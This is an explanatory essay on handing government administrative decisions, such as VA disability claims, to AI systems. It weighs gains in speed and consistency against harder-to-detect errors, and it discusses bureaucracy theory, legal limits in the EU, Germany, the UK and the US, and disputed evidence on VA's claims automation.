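# Delegating government decisions to AI: what is gained, what is lost, and who notices the mistakes

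## Government decisions and the AI systems that now make or prepare them

An administrative decision is a public body's ruling on the case of one person or firm. For example, a welfare office grants a benefit, a consulate refuses a visa, or a tax authority sets what a household owes. Large agencies issue millions of these rulings, and since the 1960s they have given computers a growing share of the work. Computers first printed the letters and later applied the rules. With artificial intelligence (AI), they can now read the evidence and propose an outcome, or issue one without an official looking at the case.

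Delegating government decisions to AI can make them faster and more consistent, and can let each one draw on more information. It can also leave less room for unusual cases and make mistakes harder to notice. Governments overlook their own mistakes too, so how much that last risk matters depends on whether AI systems are worse at recognising errors than the agencies that use them, which is still an open question.

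### One claim from application to appeal

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, described the programme to Congress in *VA Disability Benefits*. A veteran who worked beside aircraft engines and is losing her hearing, for example, can file a claim. VA has to establish that her service caused the hearing loss or made it worse. A medical examiner, who may work for a contractor, tests her hearing. A claims processor then uses a published schedule to assign a rating, a percentage representing the average loss of earning capacity, and sets the date from which payment runs. VA sends her the decision by letter, and she can appeal.

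Errors can occur at each of these points. Service records may be missing. The examination may be poor, and GAO found breakdowns in VA's procedures for regularly reviewing contractors' examinations in complex claims. The processor may pick the wrong start date, which has been harder to determine since a 2022 law on toxic exposures added to the rules. The rule itself may also be flawed. GAO reported in January 2026 that VA still decided veterans' claims partly on outdated criteria.

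Rules also change, which makes errors harder to define. In 2010 VA began to presume that military service had caused certain diseases related to Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. It then had to decide 260,000 new and previously refused claims. The earlier refusals may have followed the rules of the time correctly and still have denied money to people whom service had made ill. Anyone counting the errors of an agency or an AI system first has to choose whether to judge decisions by the rules in force at the time or by whether service in fact caused the illness.

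### Kinds of error

A wrongful refusal denies someone who qualifies, and a wrongful grant approves someone who does not. An award set too low is in effect a partial wrongful refusal. The two errors differ in cost and in how likely they are to be discovered, since a veteran whom VA underpays has a reason to appeal and one whom it overpays does not.

An automated decision can have legal faults even when the payment is correct. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found in April 2026 that almost all automated decisions and letters on claims over service-connected deaths had legal or procedural problems, especially in the notices that the law requires. A widow relies on her letter to judge whether to appeal, so a defective letter can hide other mistakes from her.

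Errors also differ in their pattern. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, while systematic error shifts all similar cases in the same wrong direction. Suppose five veterans have identical hearing loss and the schedule, correctly applied, gives each a rating of 30%. If five claims processors award 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, their average is right and all of their error is noise. A computer program that awards all five veterans 20% has no noise but a systematic error of 10 percentage points.

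A common way to add up error is to square each miss and take the average, which comes to the square of the systematic error plus the variance (the usual measure of noise):

average squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

The processors score 0 + 200 and the program 100 + 0, so the program does better on this measure, although it underpays all five veterans and the processors underpay only two. The formula is sound, but it treats a point too much and a point too little as equally bad, which an agency may not want.

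Error recognition, in a government or a machine, has three steps: detecting an error, admitting it and correcting it. An agency can complete one step and stall at the next. GAO found that VA had made incorrect incentive payments to its examination contractors. VA agreed with the recommendation to correct them, but in July 2026 it still had to recalculate the payments back to 2022. Detection lag is the time between the first wrong decision and when the responsible body learns of the fault, so it covers only the first step.

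### From the rule-bound office to the software designer

The case for deciding by rule predates computers. In the chapter *Bureaucracy*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern office as a body of trained officials who work from written files, within fixed areas of authority, under general rules that a person can learn. Anyone subject to a ruling can appeal to a higher office. Weber compared the advantage of this system over its rivals, such as government by local notables in their spare time, to that of machine production over handwork. He thought it was faster, more precise and, on complicated tasks, often cheaper. It worked by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons", so a claimant can work out beforehand what she is due, and the official's opinion of her makes no difference.

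Weber conceded, in parentheses, that the bureaucratic apparatus also creates obstacles to handling business in the way "best adapted to the individuality of each case". He also noted how angrily people rejected the idea of a judge as an automaton, with documents and fees going in at the top and a verdict coming out at the bottom. He suggested that they did so because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come close to it. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber's model is an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided yardstick for comparing real offices. He did not offer it as a description or a recommendation, so it is not evidence that real officials treat like cases alike.

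In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) looked at police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. They have wide discretion, meaning they can choose between lawful outcomes or treat an unusual case differently. They also have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that, together, these choices become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended. More rules do not necessarily help, since welfare regulations, for example, can be so long and contradictory that officials can only apply them selectively.

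Lipsky gave several reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. Others require officials to respond to the individual, and society wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports the worker's self-respect and the client's belief that the worker can help. Lipsky did not offer these reasons as a defence of how officials behaved, and wrote that at worst they fell back on favouritism and stereotypes. Even so, Lipsky held in 1980 that Americans were "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines.

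The handover was already under way in parts of the Netherlands. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it through the office that awarded student grants. In its early decades, the office was a street-level bureaucracy in Lipsky's sense. Officials knew many of their applicants and judged each one's talent and need. They might give a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head concluded that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education.

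Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, the office linked its computers to those of other agencies, and typing jobs began to disappear as well. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, staff build and maintain the software, answer general questions and handle complaints, but they don't routinely work on individual cases.

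Discretion moved with the work to the system designers, who had to decide what a vague legal term would mean in the program and which records would count as income. Those choices settled thousands of grants at once. Designers once turned the rules on students' travel expenses into code, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers as the new policy makers and ask who holds them to account. They also describe a loss they call digital rigidity. When Dutch prosecutors still handled speeding fines, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might pay less. The automated scheme of 1990 fixed the fine, and the law no longer allowed the reduction.

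Later research suggests that automation does not always take away officials' discretion. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reviews studies in which front-line staff kept some discretion by adjusting what they entered into the computer. This hidden discretion is harder to supervise than discretion used openly.

### Types of system and degrees of delegation

The Dutch grant software was a rule-based system, in which people wrote the rules and the computer applied them. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions, based on what each technology allows officials, auditors and citizens to do.

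Rule-based systems are the easiest to trace, though thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. Even a clear rule can affect people in ways nobody intended. For example, a program that refuses a benefit after six months without work may exclude women on maternity leave, even though none of its rules refer to them.

Many machine-learning systems produce a score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model trained on past child-welfare records rates a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and an auditor can see how much weight each factor carries. More complex models often predict better, but auditors can't inspect them this way and have to test how their outputs change across different cases.

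Language models are learned systems that a company trains on vast amounts of text. An agency can then direct them in ordinary language to summarise a medical file or draft a decision, without having to build a model itself. But the agency may be tempted to rely on the supplier's general test results. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about local rules, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also give a fluent explanation of its output that does not match how it produced that output, which is a problem where the law entitles a claimant to reasons.

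An agent is typically a language model that uses tools, such as databases and forms, to carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal. An official can check a score before acting on it, but an agent may already have taken some actions by the time an official checks its work, so someone has to supervise it while it runs.

These differences matter when interpreting the best-known disasters. Michigan's false fraud findings against unemployed people and Australia's Robodebt scheme of unlawful welfare debts both came from rule-based software, while the Dutch childcare-benefit affair combined a learned risk score with harsh enforcement by officials. Rystrøm and colleagues note that failures in US benefit platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS typically came from wrongly coded rules. Of the 91 influential papers on AI in government that they examined, 41% drew broader conclusions than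 the system studied could support.

So anyone who applies a lesson from Robodebt to language models has to show that it carries over. One lesson that carries over well is that mistakes can slip through when no official looks at a case until the claimant objects. Lessons that depend on how a miscoded rule fails carry over badly. Such a rule fails the same way on every similar case, and a programmer can find and repair the faulty line of code. A language model may fail on one wording of a claim and succeed on another, and it has no faulty line to repair. It may also correctly interpret a letter about unusual circumstances that the old form had no box for.

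How much an agency delegates is separate from which technology it buys. In decision support, a system gathers evidence, scores a case or recommends an outcome, and an official decides. For example, VA uses a model to pick out suspicious changes to veterans' bank details, which investigators then review. It estimates that one or two in every 1,000 changes are fraudulent. In full automation, the system issues a decision without an official looking at the case. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014, while officials handled the cases with a possible fraud risk or an international element. They also report that computers settled about 90% of the country's 11 million yearly tax returns.

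The border between systems that make decisions and systems that prepare them is less firm than the definitions suggest. The Dutch grants officer who pressed a button in the early 1980s was formally responsible for the decision, but the computer had in practice made it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has the same effect. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system (software that encodes specialists' rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. They took this as a sign that partial automation might be the worst of the three arrangements. One early study of rule-based tools is not enough to show whether this holds for today's systems, but it is evidence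 against assuming that adding an official always makes a decision safer.

### Use in late 2026

VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025. It expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. AI would then assess the claim of the veteran with hearing loss before any official did. Brookings' *For AI to make government work better, reduce risk and increase transparency* reports that US federal agencies disclosed 710 uses in 2023 and 1,757 in 2024. Canada's first federal register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of them serve the government's own staff, and that the entries tend to leave out the human judgement and training needed to run the systems.

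Such counts measure adoption and are a poor guide to how many decisions AI affects, because a tool for drafting emails and a tax system that settles ten million returns a year would each count as one use.

AI agents are the newest of these systems. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, July 2026) described US states using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, from the same trade outlet (October 2026), reported agents taking on permits, benefit claims and document validation. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, originally a rule-based chatbot, around a language model that can query the state's databases, and hopes it will eventually coordinate different agencies' agents. Rystrøm and colleagues, writing in June, knew of no test that accurately measured how well agents handle administrative work.

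Applicants use AI too, and this may be increasing the number of requests governments receive. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of AI driving such a surge, across 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. These attributions come from officials or secondary sources, and only some of the surges the paper charts began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Still, an office with more claims and no more staff has a strong reason to automate.

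Staff cuts have the same effect. GAO calls it vital to oversight to have a "human in the loop", an official who reviews the system's output and makes the final decision. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, October 2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture no longer thought this arrangement could continue.

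## Deciding which decisions to hand over

An office with more claims than its staff can handle has to choose which decisions to delegate. It should consider each decision separately, because a single programme contains many. In the hearing-loss claim, for example, a system could be a good choice for finding service records but a poor one for judging what caused the loss.

For each decision, the agency can work through five questions:

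1. How complex is a typical case? Long chains of rules and facts favour a computer, which does not lose its place.
2. How often do circumstances arise that nobody foresaw? Frequent surprises favour people, or at least a quick way to reach one.
3. How much discretion does the law grant? Where the law fixes one outcome for each set of facts, a program can apply it. Where it leaves room for choice, that choice passes to whoever designs the system, as it did in the Dutch grants office.
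4. How bad is each kind of error, and can the agency undo it? Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants need separate answers. Back pay can make up for a late benefit, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened while the claimant waited.
5. Does anyone ever learn the right answer? A tax office can compare a return with an employer's records. An asylum office cannot find out what would have happened to the people it allowed to stay.

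One answer can outweigh the others, so they can't be added up into a score. The risk of a grave and irreversible error can rule out full automation even where the law is clear and surprises are rare, unless the agency has good evidence that the system errs less often than its officials. Such evidence is hard to get if nobody ever learns what the right decision was.

### Complexity and surprise

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith classified organisations' environments on a grid of complexity and uncertainty. Lee (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence and Bureaucracy*, used this grid to assess how far computers could take over managers' work. Complexity is roughly the number of inferences needed to plan what to do. Uncertainty is the amount of genuine surprise, as distinct from known risk. A driver who packs a spare tyre has planned for a puncture, but an earthquake on the route forces her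 to start planning again.

Lee argued that rules work best where complexity is high and uncertainty is low, whether clerks or computers follow them. A surprise means rewriting the rules, which takes time. Individual discretion works better where work is simple but unpredictable, because people adapt quickly, but their memory and judgement start to fail once the work becomes even moderately complex. Neither approach works well for work that is both complex and unpredictable. Lee thought AI had most to offer here, since a program could try one strategy, abandon it and try another.

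Even so, Lee concluded that an ideal system would assist managers without replacing them. He imagined a vast theorem prover that would draw logical inferences from a database of statements about the organisation and its surroundings. It would need words to have fixed meanings, and Lee doubted that they do. If a programmer defines a lemon as yellow, oval, bumpy and acid, the definition includes some limes and excludes green lemons. No physical property is common to all chairs, and a manufacturer who sells a bag of shredded foam as a chair may change what counts as one. Lee thought this was because meaning is social. A shopper who can't tell a lemon from a yellow lime relies on the supermarket, which relies on a chain of suppliers that leads back to a botanist.

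Lee's other objection was that computers have no preferences of their own. A chess program plays to win because its designers chose that goal. He granted that someone might build a machine with preferences, but thought society would neither let it indulge them at people's expense nor hold it responsible for the results. Officials' own values also help an organisation keep up with the society around it, whereas a mechanical bureaucracy can go on pursuing goals that are no longer useful.

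Language models have weakened the objection about meaning. They learn from an enormous range of ordinary usage, so they can recognise a beanbag as a chair without a list of properties and recognise that "my ex still sleeps on the sofa" may matter to whether a claimant lives alone. An agency can also change a model's instructions in minutes, which makes some surprises easier to deal with. But how people use a word does not settle how the law should apply it. If a new living arrangement becomes common, a court or legislature has to decide whether it counts as a household, because a model has no authority to do so even if it predicts the ruling correctly.

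The objection about preferences has held up better. Developers can train a model to favour some outcomes over others, but a claimant still needs a person or institution to answer for the choice. Lee warned against arguing that managers' work is too unstructured for computers, because technology keeps solving problems that people had thought impossible. Anyone who wants to keep a decision with officials permanently should therefore base the argument more on who answers for the decision than on what AI can't yet do.

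### Discretion

Lee pointed out that a perfectly rationalised bureaucracy would have no discretion, because every action would be either obligatory or forbidden. Conventional software comes close to this. An official may be free to accept a late application from someone who was in hospital, but a programmer has to specify in advance when the computer will accept one.

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy expected AI to make tasks that require real decisions cheaper, easier to scale up and sometimes better done, but saw serious problems for equity, manageability and political acceptance. In a separate 2019 article, Bullock sorted tasks by complexity and uncertainty, as Lee had, and expected AI to take over those low in both. Lee was more willing to give computers complex work. Language models can now read a file of several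 hundred pages, so Lee's view of complexity looks like the better guide, and uncertainty is the stronger reason for caution.

A language model can also apply a vague standard directly. An agency could instruct it to accept late applications where there is "good reason" and leave it to weigh each excuse. This is more flexible than a fixed list of excuses, but the model then exercises discretion that the legislature gave to officials. The law may not allow this, even if the model decides sensibly.

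### Comparing a system with the officials it would replace

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, treat automation as a choice between two imperfect procedures. They say an agency should consider machine learning only if it has enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of relevant data, and data representative of the people the system will be used to judge.

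Cary Coglianese, a law professor, illustrated some of these conditions in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. He pointed out that it is easier to collect comparable X-rays of miners who claim benefits for black lung disease than comparable evidence of whether asylum seekers have a well-founded fear of persecution. Goals can also be harder to define than they look. US regulators once judged medicine packaging by how well it kept children out, then found that adults who struggled to open the containers were leaving them open.

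Language models have reduced the amount of data an agency needs, because it no longer has to train a model on thousands of its own past cases. It still needs a good number of correctly decided cases to test the model.

If the preconditions hold, the agency needs a way to weigh the two procedures. One candidate comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to one before the payments stopped. To decide how much procedure a person is due, courts weigh three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including its costs. In a simplified form, a safeguard is worth having if:

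reduction in the risk of error × harm done by an error > cost of the safeguard per case

Suppose a second look by an official costs $40 and prevents one wrongful refusal in every 200 cases. If each wrongful refusal does $10,000 of harm, the second look prevents an average of $50 of harm per case, so it is worth the money. Courts don't calculate this precisely, and the calculation leaves out the value of being heard.

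Coglianese notes that agencies could use the same test to choose between officials and a machine, but the result would nearly always depend on accuracy, because the claimant's stake is the same whoever decides and the machine is usually cheaper. A full cost-benefit analysis would consider more factors, but it would have to measure them all in a common unit. Suppose a system is more accurate overall but makes more errors against a racial group that has long faced discrimination. Coglianese doubts that anyone can put a meaningful price on that loss to compare it with the savings, and instead recommends a checklist on which the agency rates each procedure as good, mixed or poor on each criterion. This is more practical, though it lets the agency, which keeps the savings, decide how much weight to give each criterion.

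All of this rests on the claim that a system should be compared with real officials, who get tired, disagree with each other and fall behind, rather than ideal ones. The claim has considerable merit. Coglianese and Lai cite evidence that rulings on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, also by Coglianese and Lai, mentions a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns in early 2022. Even a perfectly careful official does not help a taxpayer waiting for a refund if the official never reaches her return.

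But there are options besides the new system and the present office. The tax agency planned to deal with its backlog by hiring up to 10,000 people, and a legislature could simplify the rules. Almost any system will look good if an agency compares it only with an office that it has left short of staff.

The comparison also has to use the system's performance in actual use, because a supplier's test results describe an ideal machine, much as a training manual describes an ideal official. Coglianese suggests running a system alongside officials for a trial period and evaluating it again soon after it replaces them, before the agency loses the expertise it would need to return to human decisions.

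Some comparisons are difficult even with good records. Coglianese and Lai cite research estimating that a bail algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. The researchers could observe new crimes only among defendants judges had released, so they had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Finally, a system can make fewer mistakes than the current office and still make unlawful decisions. If officials wrongly refuse 20% of qualified claimants and a system wrongly refuses 15%, claimants as a group are better off with the system, but the agency still owes money to the 15%. Comparing the system with real officials is therefore the right way to decide whether to switch, but a poor way to judge whether its error rate is acceptable.

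### Letting a system grant but not refuse

An agency can also divide a decision by its outcome, letting software grant applications but leaving refusals to officials. This is called one-sided delegation. In Canada, for example, software can find simple visa applications eligible, but officers make all the refusals. Software for fraud checks could likewise be allowed to clear people but not accuse them. One-sided delegation makes most sense where a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful grant.

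The agency has to decide how likely an applicant must be to qualify before the system can grant the application without review. Suppose that a wrongful grant costs $1,000, and that an official's review costs $50 and catches every applicant who does not qualify. Review pays for itself only if the chance that the applicant does not qualify is above 5%, so the system can grant applications below that level. If officials catch only half of the unqualified applicants, the threshold rises to 10%. This assumes that the system's estimates are reliable, meaning that about one in 20 of the applicants given a 5% chance of not qualifying do not in fact qualify.

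One-sided delegation does little to protect the people harmed by wrongful grants. They include taxpayers, other applicants when the budget is fixed, and recipients if the agency later demands its money back. A wrongly granted pilot's licence puts passengers at risk.

An award set too low can also go unnoticed because it counts as a grant, so the agency has to treat anything short of the full claim as a refusal and send it to an official. It also has to check the letters, because there were defects in those VA sent with its automated grants to survivors.

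Applicants the system does not approve wait longer, and the official who opens the file knows that the system did not approve it. If she takes this as a sign that something is wrong, the system has influenced the refusal without formally making it. The agency could weaken that signal by also sending officials some cases the system would have approved.

### Legal limits in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last of these. If the decision uses health data, they also need either explicit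 consent or a substantial public interest.

A system can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an official is involved. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, which remains unchanged for now. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop this change. The governments agreed their position in October 2026, but Parliament is not due to settle its own until February, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger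 Datenschutz*.

German law adds a stricter condition for most administrative decisions. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor leeway in applying a vague legal term. The rule for social benefits is looser. An agency may automate these decisions unless something about the case calls for an official, but it must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

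The UK loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction on automated decisions inherited from the GDPR. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

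Coglianese and Lai found nothing in US constitutional or administrative law that inherently bars automation, although they expect courts to strike down careless uses. A system that only informs a decision is easier to defend. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to use a risk score in sentencing because the score had not determined the sentence.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, document the design and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use them must assess the effects on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

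These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in service by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must bring all their high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030. An agency that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The act's recitals also exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so the act may not cover programs like the one behind Robodebt.

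### Three cases

The table applies the five questions to three decisions and suggests an arrangement for each.

| | Resident's parking permit | Disability claim for hearing loss | Removal of a child from a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low | High | High |
| Surprises | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
| Discretion | Almost none | Some, mainly in judging the cause | Wide |
| Harm from error | Small and reversible | Serious, and only partly reversible | Grave and often irreversible |
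| Right answer becomes known | Usually | In part | Seldom |
| Suggested arrangement | Full automation, with an official on request | Automated grants in clear cases | Decision by officials and a court, with AI helping to search the file |

A resident's parking permit depends on an address, a vehicle and a fee. A rule-based program can check all three against official records, and a language model would add cost and unpredictability for little gain. The program can refuse permits as well as grant them, since a resident knows whether she lives in the street and can easily object. The council still needs an official for people whose circumstances the form doesn't cover, such as a woman in a refuge who can't disclose her address. It should also suspend parking fines while an objection is open, or the fines from a small error will mount up. A disabled driver's badge concerns parking too, but it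 depends on a medical assessment, so the council should treat it more like the disability claim.

In the hearing-loss claim, turning test results into a rating takes many steps but is usually predictable, so it suits software. Judging whether aircraft noise caused the loss may depend on a missing record or a later job in a noisy factory. VA could let a system gather the evidence and grant a claim in full when the records and tests leave little doubt. Officials would handle refusals, ratings lower than the veteran sought and disputes over the cause. VA can check afterwards whether a rating followed the schedule, but it will rarely know for certain what caused the hearing loss. A high accuracy figure for such a system might therefore measure only its agreement with past officials. In the EU, an agency would also need legal authority to automate decisions that use health data.

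When an authority considers removing a child, either error can be catastrophic. A child wrongly left at home may die, and one removed without need loses her family. Letting AI make only one of the two decisions doesn't help, because neither is a safe default. If the authority removes the child, nobody learns whether she would have been safe at home, and if she stays, abuse may remain hidden. A model trained on past removals would learn to predict what agencies did, including their mistakes.

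The case is also complex and unpredictable, and Lee expected AI to be most useful in such cases. A language model might find a forgotten hospital report among thousands of pages, and a child could die if that report is missed. This is a strong argument for using AI to support the decision, but a weak one for delegating it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law to suggest that some matters should stay non-delegable, or at least under close human direction. Its examples are thresholds for critical AI risks and the military use of autonomous AI, because of what they mean for human life, and the same reasoning applies to taking a child from her parents. A social worker and a judge should make that decision and answer for it, and they need to be able to open the original documents behind any AI summary.

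## Estimating the gains in speed, consistency and use of information

An agency that has found a decision worth delegating still has to estimate the gains. It can measure speed in days, consistency by comparing decisions on similar cases, and use of information by checking predictions against what later happened. All three measures are easy to misread, mostly because other things change at the same time or the agency sees only some of the outcomes.

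### Speed

The average VA disability claim took 141.5 days in January 2025 and 80.7 days by spring 2026, a fall of 43%, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet. VA officials attributed much of the drop to automation.

The main tool, Automated Decision Support, retrieves medical and service records and summarises them for the official who decides the claim. In an example from Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, the tool checks whether and when a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, then shows the official which conditions her claim meets.

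Software aimed at this stage could plausibly save a lot of time. Paul Shute, a former director of VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse, a military news site, that making the decision was one of the quickest parts of a claim. Gathering and digesting the evidence and then getting a decision to the veteran took up about 86% of the wait. But part of that time is spent waiting for medical examinations and private doctors' records, and reading files faster would not speed those up.

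The timing also makes it hard to credit the tool with the whole fall. VA first piloted it in 2021, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*. Yet the average claim still took 152 days in fiscal year 2024, according to *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, Gallucci's statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars. VA responds that it has kept extending the tool to more medical conditions.

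Meanwhile, VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and by 2025 many had had time to learn the job. In 2025 it raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. It was also working through the wave of claims that followed the 2022 law on toxic exposures. The backlog (claims pending for more than 125 days) had already fallen by more than a third from its 2024 peak before January 2025.

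VA had expected the backlog to fall steeply. In *Ranking Member Takano's Remarks at Hearing on VA Disability Claims Backlog*, Takano (2026), the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, cites an October 2022 VA projection that the backlog would peak at about 450,000 claims and drop to roughly 100,000 by February 2025. He argues that the improvement was therefore no extraordinary turnaround. The backlog fell below 100,000 a year later than projected, but veterans had also filed far more claims than VA expected. The projection is good evidence that much of the fall would have happened anyway, but it doesn't show how much the tool added, and VA's forecasters may have assumed some automation.

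Shrinking a queue shortens the wait even if nobody works faster. In a steady queue:

average wait = claims pending ÷ claims finished per day

Suppose an office has 600,000 pending claims and finishes 5,000 a day, so the average wait is 120 days. If temporary overtime cuts the number pending to 400,000, the wait falls to 80 days with daily output back at 5,000. Someone who saw only the two averages could easily attribute the drop to software installed in the meantime.

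The average also measures the time to any decision, right or wrong. John Cordle, a Navy veteran, filed a claim for sleep apnoea in 2022 and received three denials before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved it. If first decisions take 80 days and one veteran in ten needs another 300 days to get a mistake corrected, the average time to a correct decision is 110 days.

*The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reported that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which VA takes a second look at a claim, had doubled since January 2025. VA responded to similar concerns by saying that veterans still appealed about 11 to 13% of decisions, according to *Faster, Better, or Both?* (The Nimitz Group, 2026), a summary of the April 2026 hearing. Both can be true, because VA is making a record number of decisions and appeals rise with that number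 even if the share appealed stays the same.

To isolate the tool's effect, VA would have to compare similar claims with and without it. Comparing automated claims with the rest would overstate the tool's benefit, because it gets the easier ones. A 2024 presentation on the website of SOCOM, the US Special Operations Command, indicates that a claim goes to staff if VA has refused the same condition before, if service treatment records are missing, or if the claim involves sexual trauma. VA could instead withhold the tool from a random sample of eligible claims, or extend it to new conditions in random order. VA should also measure staff time, not just waiting time. GAO's chief scientist told Congress that employees can spend so long correcting an AI tool's mistakes that it makes their job harder, U.S. Medicine reported.

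VA has been wrong about time savings before. It promoted an earlier classifier, CAAPI, as saving three to five days per decision. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that an innovation fellow at the department analysed 716,000 claims and found that CAAPI slowed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. VA withdrew the classifier in July 2021, conceding that it probably did not reduce waiting times, and removed the fellow the same month. In September 2026 an appeals court revived the fellow's whistleblower case without ruling on its merits.

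### The dispute over accuracy

Faster decisions are a doubtful gain if more of them are wrong. VA says accuracy has not fallen, and cites a rate of about 94% over 12 months, the highest in two years. That rate is the share of individual medical issues that VA decided correctly. Many veterans claim for several issues at once, and Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out at the April hearing that 83.31% of whole claims had no errors.

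The two figures are compatible. If VA has a 94% chance of getting each issue right and errors are independent, it has about an 83% chance (0.94³) of getting every issue right in a three-issue claim. VA prefers the issue rate because it helps managers locate problems, but the claim rate better shows how many veterans are affected. VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims in fiscal year 2026 up to 22 March, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. If 83% of those claims were free of errors, roughly 240,000 contained at least one, though not every error changes what a veteran receives.

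The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The issue rate was close to 97% in spring 2022, and the department says it had fallen to 90% by the end of the Biden administration. Accuracy has risen since then while waiting times fell, which counts against the idea that VA became faster by accepting more errors. But accuracy is still below both its 2022 level and VA's 98% target. Some observers blame the earlier drop on the thousands of new staff. If they are right, the staff's growing experience might explain the recovery as well as the tool does.

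VA gets its figures from specialists who review three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater every month. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, compared this to police officers investigating themselves. Random sampling is still a sounder basis for an error rate than complaints, provided that the reviewers look beyond the tool's summary, since otherwise they will miss whatever the tool missed. VA told Congress that it did not track quality separately for overtime work.

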